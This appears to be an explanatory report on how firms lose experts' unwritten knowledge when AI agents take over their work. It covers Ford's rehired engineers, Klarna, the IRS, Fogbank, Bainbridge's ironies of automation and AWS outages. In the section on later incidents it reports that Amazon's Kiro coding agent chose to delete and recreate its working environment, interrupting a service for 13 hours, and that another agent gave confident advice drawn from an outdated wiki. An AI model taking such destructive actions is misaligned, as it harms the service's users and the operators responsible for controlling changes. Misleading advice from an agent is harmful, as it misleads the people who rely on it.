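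Employers choose which reason to give for job cuts. A chief executive who has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to cite AI, because investors tend to favor companies that seem to be getting more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff. The figures could therefore be too high or too low, though the incentive to impress investors makes it likely that some firms cite AI because others have.

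Bussewitz (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* that some "AI-related" cuts free up money to develop and deploy AI. In those cases, AI does not necessarily take over the work.

Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs and attributes all the cuts to AI. Agents take over the work of 40 people. The company cuts another 35 jobs to pay for computing and 25 because it lost a large customer. A count based on the announcement would attribute all 100 to AI. All 100 people take some knowledge with them, but agents have to work without that knowledge in only 40 of the jobs.

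Challenger and the job-market data company Lightcast hold that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Outsiders judging such announcements could then at least ask whether the AI is doing that work.

### What happened at Ford

Ford had increasingly relied on automated systems to keep its cars free of faults, including more than 900 AI-powered cameras in its plants and automated tools for designing vehicles (Sellers, 2026, *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*). In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the results had disappointed them. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a good car. In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality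 Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, he admitted that "we didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to the company's most knowledgeable engineers.

According to TechSpot, the executives said that experienced engineers had left, and that much of what they had learned over many generations of cars was undocumented, so it never reached the data Ford used to train its systems. A design requirement might give the temperature a hose has to withstand, for example, but not that hoses routed a certain way tend to wear through. An engineer who had dealt with that fault would know to look for it.

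Over three years, Ford assembled about 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. They run mandatory weekly meetings where engineers check each other's designs for likely failures before a part reaches a factory. They also train younger colleagues, have reprogrammed the AI tools, and now help decide what data Ford collects for those tools and how to interpret it.

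Ford still uses AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, describes a system that uses ordinary smartphone cameras to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator when one looks wrong. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. It is easy to check whether a hose is attached properly, so the task requires little of a veteran engineer's knowledge.

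The executives were speaking just before the market research company JD Power (2026) released a survey of 78,514 people who had bought or leased new cars, which asked about problems in the first 90 days. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the fewest of any mass-market brand, after ranking tenth among them the year before. Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) reports that Ford's figure fell by 41. The industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175, so a little over half of Ford's improvement was in excess of the industry average.

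It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the veterans. Ford had also set up a 40-person team to check software quality and added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI, and its leaders credited closer cooperation between the engineering, manufacturing and supply teams. According to a social media post reproduced by TTNews, apparently from a Ford employee, the company improved most in infotainment, the screens and software for music, maps and phones. Infotainment was the only category in which the industry as a whole got worse. The software team and its tests seem a likelier cause of Ford's progress there than veterans looking for flaws in hardware.

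The survey also covers only the first three months of ownership, while a design flaw may take years to cause a recall. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States in June 2026. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones but would not say when. Motor1 (2026) reports that Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026 than in 2025, though they might affect more vehicles. According to The Autopian (2026), a car magazine, it will take a couple of years to know whether the veterans have solved the problem.

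### Whether Ford had replaced its engineers with AI

Many headlines gave a simpler account. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) and *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) both describe Ford as dismissing engineers in favor of AI, as does the title of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*.

The executives' statements don't support this. They said that Ford had relied too much on automated systems and had neglected its experienced engineers, many of whom left before anyone used what they knew. In the accounts of their briefing, they do not say that Ford dismissed engineers because AI could do their jobs. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, found Poon vague about why people had left, and describes the 350 as a mix of rehires, new hires and promoted staff. Ford can't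 have replaced all of them with AI if some had never worked there and others had never left. Fortune first published Rogelberg's story as *Ford realized AI wasn't capable of taking human jobs years ago* and later changed the headline to one about mentoring younger workers and getting more out of AI.

The departures may have had more to do with cutting costs. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) connects the hiring to earlier job cuts, and the number matches Ford's 2019 announcement that it would cut about 7,000 salaried jobs worldwide to save money. If these are the same cuts, many of the departures came several years before today's AI agents. But Ford has not published when or why the engineers it later wanted back left, so some may have left because managers expected automation to replace them.

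If the cost-cutting explanation is right, cost-cutting rather than AI caused Ford's loss of knowledge, and that loss then made the AI worse. Other carmakers have lost knowledge without AI being involved. An editor's note in The Autopian describes how experienced people at Chrysler took payoffs to leave during its financial crises, and how the company had written down too few of its practices to manage without them.

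Ford's cameras and design tools also did not work through whole tasks, as AI agents do, but the case is still relevant because agents start from the same kind of documents and data. Ford could turn to former engineers and suppliers' engineers who still knew how to build cars, an advantage many firms will lack.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, the Swedish installment-payment company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of about 700 full-time agents. The next year it began recruiting people for customer service again. Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. He was concerned about the quality of service. A customer who is upset about a refund may want someone who will listen and can make an exception,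 and a capable new representative could learn to do that in a few weeks. Nothing Klarna has said suggests that the chatbot failed because it lacked knowledge that only former staff had.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The workers' union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologized and told the staff they could keep their jobs. It had misjudged how many people it needed to answer the phones, which is a different mistake from losing what experienced staff know.

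The three cases look alike in a headline, but they have different causes and remedies.

| Cause | When trouble appears | What fixes it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | In unusual situations, or when something changes | Someone who has the missing knowledge | Ford |
| Poor service | From the start, in requests the AI handles badly | A better system, or any capable person | Klarna |
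| Miscounted demand | When there is more work than expected | More capacity of any kind | Commonwealth Bank |

Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that firms don't spend enough time working out how their staff do things before they hand the work to AI. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed to useful work outside people's job descriptions, such as building trust in a team. Both described tacit knowledge or something close to it, but neither traced a particular company's rehiring to it.

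### Where substitution has held up

Klarna is also one of the clearer successes. In November 2025, after the chief executive's admission, Klarna reported that its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million. Its own workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mainly because it did not replace people who left, and its revenue had more than doubled. It brought in some people for the conversations the assistant handled badly and left the rest to the assistant.

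Salesforce, which sells business software, made a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that it had reduced customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were handling around half the conversations. He said customers were about as satisfied with the agents as with people. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that IBM's total workforce had grown because it used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople.

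At all three companies, AI took over requests that come in constantly and mostly have a written answer, such as how to change a password or when a payment is due. If the agent gets one wrong, the customer usually complains within a day, so the company can correct it. This is consistent with Ton and Huckman's finding that turnover did less damage in stores that followed set procedures.

These accounts have the same weakness as the reversals because they come from the companies themselves. Salesforce and IBM sell AI systems to other firms, and Klarna sold shares to the public in 2025. The accounts also cover only a year or two, which is long enough to learn whether customers are satisfied but perhaps not whether anyone can still handle a rare billing system failure.

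Firms can also do well with AI without replacing people. Sellers describes a 2026 analysis by the consulting firm PwC of more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries. It found that companies more exposed to AI were increasing their headcount faster than others, and that the firms with the largest productivity gains used AI mainly to extend what their experts could do. PwC advises companies on adopting AI, so it may have an interest in reporting gains. The analysis also can't show that keeping people caused the gains, because successful companies may have more money for both AI and staff.

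### How often firms rehire

Employers who cut jobs for AI have hired people back often enough for the practice to get a nickname, the "AI boomerang". Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, a British company that sells tools for assessing job applicants and employees, told Bussewitz that people at SHL were asking two years earlier whether this would happen, and that it now does. The article quotes no figure from her.

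Managers in finance, marketing, law and health care told Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns fees when companies hire, that they had filled jobs similar to those they had cut because of AI. They said the work needed human oversight and skills such as quality control and managing relationships. Bussewitz does not report how many managers took part or what share had rehired, so a rehiring rate can't be calculated from their answers either.

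Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI. If that is typical, most firms in customer service, the field where AI agents are most common, had no such cuts to reverse at the time.

Bussewitz concludes that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Beaumont told her that companies don't always announce them, especially if shareholders had welcomed the cuts. But reporters are more likely to write about a company that rehires than about one whose agents do the job adequately, so the published cases could overstate the problem as easily as understate it.

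### What would show that lost knowledge was the cause

A company that wants to know why its results got worse could check, for each error, whether the agent had the information it needed. If an agent pays a supplier twice although the invoice was marked as paid, the company has a reliability problem. If the agent releases the quarter-end payments at one o'clock because no document mentions finance's corrections, the company has lost knowledge. The company can test whether a missing fact caused an error by giving the agent that fact and seeing whether the error disappears when it runs the same case again.

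Rehiring can also show whether a company lost knowledge specific to it or only general skill. If Marta fixes the payments within an hour of coming back and an equally skilled outsider needs three weeks, the difference is mostly what she knew about the company. If the outsider is just as quick, the company was only short of a good engineer. Ford hired both former employees and people from suppliers, so it could compare the kinds of faults each group found.

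The most convincing evidence would come from comparing teams. Suppose a large company has four groups of similar teams and counts each group's errors per 1,000 software changes.

| | Experts stayed | Experts left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make the changes | 10 | 14 |
| Agents make the changes | 8 | 20 |

In this invented example, agents make fewer errors than staff when the experts are still there. Losing the experts adds 4 errors when staff make the changes and 12 when agents do. A company that replaced its staff with agents and lost its experts at the same time would see errors double from 10 to 20. It might blame the agents, even though they did badly only without the experts.

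This comparison is fair only if the experts didn't leave because their teams were already in trouble. Retirements at a fixed age would meet that condition, as did the sudden deaths that Jäger and colleagues studied. The company would also need to keep counting through several quarter ends and at least one major change to its systems, because lost knowledge may not matter until then. No company has published such figures, although people have asked the same question about departed experts after outages at Amazon.

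## Running and changing critical infrastructure with fewer people who understand it

People ask that question about Amazon's outages because so many other organizations run on its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Major cloud services count as critical infrastructure, along with power, water, payments and telecoms, because their failure would seriously harm the public. Engineers design such systems to run for long periods with little human help, so good performance doesn't show that anyone still understands them.

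### Why routine operation can look healthy

An electricity company or a payments network has usually automated its routine work, added spare capacity, and used many past mistakes to improve its equipment and procedures. All of this keeps working after the people responsible for it leave. Their knowledge matters mainly when the operator has to change the system, deal with a rare fault, or restart everything in the right order after a complete shutdown.

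The occasions when tacit knowledge is needed can be far apart. Suppose only two engineers at a water utility would recognize a fault that occurs about once every four years, and the utility lets both go. If these faults occur at random, there is a 78% chance (e^−0.25) that none will occur in the first year and a 61% chance that none will occur in the first two. A manager who reviewed the decision after a year would probably conclude that the utility had saved two salaries with no ill effect.

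Recent events at the IRS, the US tax agency, show how a change can expose a loss of knowledge that routine work hides. According to *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, 17,047 IRS employees, about 17% of the workforce, left in 2025 through deferred resignation and early retirement. The 2025 filing season went much as usual because the IRS required filing-season staff who accepted these offers to stay until it ended.

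GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that the IRS processed about 98% of the 177 million returns it received in the next season, the same share as the year before, but that the average paper return from an individual took 30 days to process, up from 16. Two systems that the IRS uses for paper returns were not ready for changes in the tax law. One could not process the new returns for the first six weeks of 2026, and the other could not process them at any point in the season. IRS officials attributed this to the recent loss of experienced staff who handled IT purchases, which delayed the orders for reprogramming.

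Paper returns made up only 5% of the total, so the problem could hardly have shown up in the overall figure. The IRS also limited the damage by sending 3.7 million business returns to outside companies for scanning, more than eight times as many as the year before. Lost knowledge was only one cause of the delays, since the unit that processes returns also had 18% fewer staff and a government shutdown had held up hiring. Government cuts caused the departures, and AI had not taken over the work.

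Staff losses made it harder for the IRS to adopt AI. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025, including dozens of people whose job was to design, introduce and oversee AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), staff left at such short notice that those who remained lacked the knowledge to continue some projects. Sometimes the agency didn't know whether a project was active, paused or canceled.

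### One change, from request to rollback

Marta's company sends its payment file to a bank. Suppose the bank processes the file with a program written in 1984 in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that many banks and government agencies still use. The two engineers who knew the program best have retired. AI agents now do most of the maintenance, and an engineer who joined three years ago approves their work.

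The clearing house through which banks exchange payments asks a bank to allow payment references of up to 35 characters, instead of 18, from March. The request describes the new format accurately. But in 1997 someone at the bank agreed by phone with the tax office that the last four of the 18 characters would hold a code for the type of tax. Nobody wrote this down, because everyone involved knew it.

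An agent then reads the whole program in minutes and finds 61 places that use the reference, including several that a person might have missed. But it can't find the fraud investigator who copies the references into a spreadsheet every morning, or see inside a small program whose source code the bank lost years ago.

While making the change, the agent finds a two-second pause between batches of payments, with no comment explaining it, and proposes removing it. One of the retired engineers added the pause because a machine at the clearing house lost records that arrived too quickly. The pause is useless if the clearing house has replaced that machine, but nobody at the bank knows whether it has. GAO, a federal auditor, had a similar problem. Its inspector general found that GAO had dropped a five-year plan for modernizing its IT less than 18 months after finishing it. Current officials were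 not fully aware of how that decision came about because GAO had not documented it.

The agent then writes thousands of tests, and the new version passes them all. The tests treat the reference as ordinary text because that is how the documentation describes it. Either of the retired engineers would have asked for a sample of tax payments and told the new engineer not to release the change on the 25th of the month, when large employers pay their staff.

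On the night of the release, the program starts at ten o'clock with 800,000 payments to process and handles 160,000 an hour. No alarm goes off, because every payment is valid in the new format. At one in the morning, the tax office calls to say it can't read the codes on the payments it is receiving. The engineer decides to roll back to the old version.

By then 480,000 payments have gone out. Unless someone sets a restart marker by hand, the old version starts at the top of the file and would pay those 480,000 people again. That full run would take five hours and finish at six, when the clearing house stops accepting payments. With the marker in the right place, the remaining 320,000 payments would take two hours. The old version also can't read the records the new one has already written, so someone has to convert them before the next night. The retired engineers had done all this several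 times, but the manual covers only a rollback before any payments have gone out.

The agent did some of this work better than the bank's staff would have. The trouble came from a few facts it could not look up and a recovery nobody had practiced. A rehearsal on a copy of the system would have revealed the double payments without help from retired staff. Later research on rebuilding knowledge from records suggests that an agent might also have noticed the pattern in the last four characters of old tax payments. The bank would have had to ask for the rehearsal and the search for patterns before the release, but its managers had no particular reason to think this change was risky. Mockus found at Avaya that code near a recent departure had more defects, which would have given them a reason.

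### Old systems with few people left who know them

US federal agencies depend on many systems like the bank's. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored 69 legacy systems (old systems still in use) that 24 agencies said most needed modernizing. The 11 with the worst scores were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. Both of the Treasury's systems among the 11 used COBOL and assembly language, and a shrinking number of people have the skills to support them.

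Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for its work on these systems, said in GAO's 2025 podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* that old systems cost more to maintain partly because the staff who knew how to maintain them have often retired or left the government. The systems on GAO's lists include ones that process taxes and control dams and power plants.

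Replacing such a system is a much larger change than the bank's, and agencies are often poorly prepared for it. Only three of the 11 systems had complete modernization plans, and two had none. Modernization was already under way on seven of the other eight. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring plans, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

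GAO chose the worst systems, so its list doesn't describe a typical one. Its published summary also doesn't count failures caused by a lack of expertise. AI agents can read and write COBOL, which makes the shortage of COBOL programmers less serious than it was a few years ago. They can't as easily make up for a shortage of people who know why a particular tax system treats a certain kind of return differently.

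### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the life of the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. The program needed new Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

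NNSA recognized this as one of the program's greatest risks and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory two years before full production to give staff time to relearn the process. It would practice in the pilot plant during construction. It would also consider an alternative material that was easier to make.

None of the three went as planned. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the delay halved the time for relearning. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other programs, and resumed only in 2004. NNSA dropped the alternative material at first, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An earlier NNSA review of another warhead program had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

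In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material an emergency priority for its laboratories and factories, but still postponed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing production, $23 million on developing the alternative material and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited. A widely repeated total of $92 million includes the $23 million twice.

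NNSA disputed part of this account. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe. It wrote that it had needed to rebuild a production line for a complex material from nothing and that difficulties were to be expected, but it conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the task. Another commentary by the Center argued that GAO's findings showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. Much in GAO's account supports this, since the delay in opening the factory matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly. Better management could have absorbed the loss of knowledge, but that loss is why NNSA needed two years of relearning in its schedule.

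Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old purification method had left a small amount of an impurity in one ingredient of Fogbank, and that a later production step depended on it. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity. The new method removed more of it, so the Fogbank came out worse. Once engineers understood this, they added the impurity on purpose and measured it.

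If nobody in the 1980s knew about the impurity in Fogbank, interviewing the retired staff would not have revealed it. The knowledge was in the process, and NNSA lost it when it shut the factory and changed the method. A firm that lets agents redesign its procedures could lose knowledge the same way, even if it has recorded everything its staff can tell it. The Fogbank team eventually understood the material better than the original makers had.

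### Why watching a system does not keep people ready to run it

The bank's engineer had to take over in the middle of the night from a system that normally needed no help. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people do badly at this. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where a computer controls the process and an operator watches it.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to notice when the system fails and then take control, and automation makes both tasks harder.

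Taking control of a plant requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

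Bainbridge thought people develop the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault only by using it and seeing what happens. Operators who learn it only in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those about to take over by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

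People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments on attention have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect these events, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't reliably judge which of its decisions are wrong.

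Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The bank's new engineer is in the same position as those later operators.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Where stopping a process is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. Automation should also fail obviously, because a control system that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator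 training.

The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the pilot had many tasks. The paper's case that operators lose skill is stronger than any claim that automation makes a system less safe overall. The drop in Polish doctors' detection rates after they began using AI fits the argument about skill loss.

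A practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them. The comparison holds for fading skill and attention but is weaker in two other respects. An engineer checking an agent's code often has hours rather than seconds, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Today's agents can also diagnose unfamiliar faults, which the control systems of 1983 could not, so they leave people fewer tasks. The remaining tasks include faults whose diagnosis depends on an unwritten fact, and outages that also take down the agents.

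### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, AWS's systems in northern Virginia began to fail, disrupting many customers for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault in the automation that keeps addresses up to date for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program regularly wrote plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them.

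One copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but before it applied the plan, another copy applied a later one. The slow copy then overwrote the later plan with its old one. When the faster copy cleaned up outdated plans, it deleted the one the slow copy had just applied. This left DynamoDB's address blank, and engineers had to repair it because the automation could not.

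AWS engineers identified the problem 50 minutes after it began and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours in. Most of the outage came afterward. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, and when it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, it became too overloaded to make progress. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. Further backlogs kept some services impaired until the afternoon.

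Corey Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, argued in The Register that AWS had diagnosed the problem more slowly because experienced engineers had left. He pointed to the 75 minutes between AWS's first public notice of trouble and its notice naming DynamoDB. In his view, a company can hire people who understand how internet addresses work, but not someone who remembers which obscure system to check when something goes wrong with them.

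Quinn was describing relational tacit knowledge, and his explanation is plausible. But his 75-minute figure is based on what AWS told the public. By AWS's later account, its engineers had found the source 48 minutes before the notice that named the service. That account doesn't mention staffing, so it neither confirms nor rebuts his claim. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts later that month, so those cuts can't have contributed.

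Testing Quinn's claim would require comparing how long the same teams took to diagnose similar faults before and after their experts left. AWS probably has the records needed but has not published them. The missing recovery procedure is also hard to interpret, because an engineer who had since left might have known what to do, or nobody might ever have seen the problem. AWS responded by switching off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and by building tests of the recovery process.

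During the outage, AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery. A company that relied on agents for recovery and ran them on the same cloud might have found them unavailable when it needed them.

### Two later incidents involving AI agents

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS tool customers use to track their spending had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make a change, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon said the cause was user error, because an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The incident affected one service in one region. Amazon said it now requires a second person to review access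 to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. The agent made a choice that a careful engineer probably would not have made, and the permissions let it carry that choice out. Neither account suggests that Amazon had lost someone who knew better, so the incident is evidence more about how companies control agents than about lost knowledge.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its engineers to a meeting about several outages of its retail site, and that a briefing note had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

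If Amazon's account is right, the agent was working from codified knowledge that was out of date. An engineer reading the page directly might have made the same mistake. But a reader can often tell that a page is old from its date or a mention of a team that no longer exists, and those signs disappear when an agent turns the page into a confident answer. Someone who worked on the system every day would probably have known not to trust it. Amazon has not said whether such a person had left, was working elsewhere in the company or had never existed.

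### Harm that has happened and harm that people expect

These cases support different conclusions, depending on whether anyone has shown that lost knowledge contributed and whether AI was doing the work.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that lost knowledge contributed | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | A year's delay, $69 million | GAO and NNSA agree that departures made the restart harder | None |
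| IRS paper returns, 2026 | Two systems not ready, longer waits | IRS officials blame the loss of experienced staff | None in the failure |
| AWS, October 2025 | More than 14 hours of disruption | Quinn's inference | None reported; ordinary automation failed |
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | 13 hours without one service | None published | An agent made the change |
| Amazon retail, 2026 | One of several outages | An outdated wiki; no known departure | An agent gave the advice |

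Losing experienced people has therefore damaged important public systems, and agents have contributed to outages. But in none of the five cases did an operator give experts' work to agents and then fail because the experts were gone. Such a failure is still a projection, though a reasonable one, since a missing fact should hinder an agent at least as much as a new employee. Confirming it could take years if the relevant faults are rare.

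In December 2025 an internal IRS report warned that critical systems would not be ready for the filing season, and that the units processing returns and helping taxpayers would start it with too few or undertrained staff. The report was partly right. The paper systems failed as it predicted, and average phone waits rose from 3 to 8 minutes. But the IRS issued nine out of ten direct-deposit refunds within 21 days, compared with 22 days the year before. The damage was worst where the work had changed and much smaller where well-tested systems stayed in use.

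### What regulators ask of operators

Governments have started to address the projected harm. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security agency and partners from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It asks operators to maintain those skills, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and have a way to run the equipment without AI. These recommendations are close to Bainbridge's, but they are advisory and carry no penalty for operators who ignore them.

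The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements direct organizations to manage their knowledge and information as a resource, like money or staff. National regulators decide how to enforce this. In the United States, people who operate a reactor's controls must requalify at least every two years and pass an operating test every year, so a plant can't let their skills lapse even when it runs smoothly.

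British nuclear sites also have to control any change to their organization or resources that could affect safety. Under such a rule, giving an engineer's job to an agent would require an assessment beforehand, much like replacing a pump. Most other critical infrastructure has no equivalent, and a bank or cloud company can usually cut the team that understands a system without showing anyone that it can still recover that system. Extending the rule to them would cost money and slow down changes that are mostly harmless. The assessment would also depend on somebody knowing what the engineer does. A job description might include releasing the payments every night, but probably not an agreement made by phone with the tax office in 1997.

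## Recording what staff know so that AI agents can use it

Knowledge capture means recording what staff know so that people or AI agents can use it after those staff leave. Firms have tried this for more than forty years, with mostly disappointing results. Language models make it much cheaper. Tests from 2026 suggest that a record helps an agent mainly when it contains information the agent couldn't have found itself, and only while that information is still true.

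### Why earlier attempts stalled

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for blood infections this way. An engineer would interview the specialist at length and write the rules by hand. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this step the field's bottleneck. Specialists could handle a case easily but struggled to state the rule they had followed, and every exception they remembered later required another rule. Even successful systems needed constant upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts a computer order needed, and the company's staff had to keep rewriting thousands of rules as the products changed.

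From the 1990s, many companies instead set up databases where staff could write up what they had learned. Employees had to stop working to write entries that somebody might need one day, and that person had to think to look for them. Sundaresan cites research that found a gap between what firms invested in managing knowledge and how much sharing resulted. In other work he cites, the effort of writing for a central database deters people, and how much it deters them depends on trust.

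Language models remove some of these obstacles. Marta can explain the quarter-end delay in her own words, and a model can turn her explanation into an instruction. Engineers would have had to spell out for an expert system what a quarter end is and why a firm avoids paying a supplier twice, but a language model's training already covers both. An agent can also read the record every time it does the task, so no colleague has to remember that the record exists. But someone or something still has to bring up the fact before it can be recorded.

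### Interviewing the expert

An AI interviewer asks experts about their work and turns the answers into notes or instructions. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, built such a system to study how 61 professionals felt about sharing what they know. Each participant handled a realistic case from their own occupation. In one, an employee had complained privately about a manager and asked the human resources specialist not to file the complaint.

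Participants wrote down what they would do and why. Two simulated coworkers then asked them in a chat what to do in the situation and why. A language model extracted separate points from the written answers and chats, labeled each as a fact, procedure or condition, and put them into a draft "skill", a package of instructions that an agent can load. Participants could correct the draft before deciding whether to share it.

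The simulated coworkers are a sensible part of the design, because people tend to explain more when someone brings them a specific problem. Marta might not mention phoning finance if an interviewer asked her to describe her job, but she almost certainly would if asked what to do when finance is still posting corrections at half past three.

The interview can miss habits Marta doesn't notice and things the interviewer doesn't know to ask about, such as a phone call. Having the expert check the result is a weak safeguard. Song and colleagues' participants made few changes to the extracted points, which could mean that the points were accurate or that people skimmed them. The study also didn't test whether an agent with these skills did the job any better. A company could find some of the gaps by running the agent on past cases and asking Marta where it went wrong, since seeing a mistake often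 reminds an expert of something she forgot to say.

### Instruction files and skills

Staff can also write for agents directly. Developers can keep a plain text instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with a program's code, and a coding agent reads it at the start of every session. The file typically explains how to build and test the program, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. A skill is a set of instructions for one recurring task, which the agent loads only when that task comes up. It may also include worked examples and small programs.

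*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes Yahoo's library of 87 skills for AI agents. Each skill is meant to combine a procedure with the tools it needs, the limits the agent must respect, an automatic check of the result and a pointer to what comes next. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. These self-reports are better evidence that engineers liked the skills than that agents made fewer mistakes.

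Written instructions often leave out the reason for them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files for agents in which 74% of the directives included no reason. An agent that has only Marta's note about the three o'clock start would make the same mistake as her successor when finance runs late.

### Whether written instructions make agents better

Several 2026 studies tested whether written help improves agents' work by giving them the same tasks with and without it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four coding agents attempted them with no file, the developers' file, or one written by a language model. The study also included 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction files of their own. *Do Context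 Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks from three projects. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared curated skills with skills that the agents had written for themselves in an earlier session.

| Test | What the agents received | Change in success rate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 tasks | File by the project's developers | +2.4%, could be chance |
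| Gloaguen and colleagues, 138 tasks | File by a language model | −2%, could be chance |
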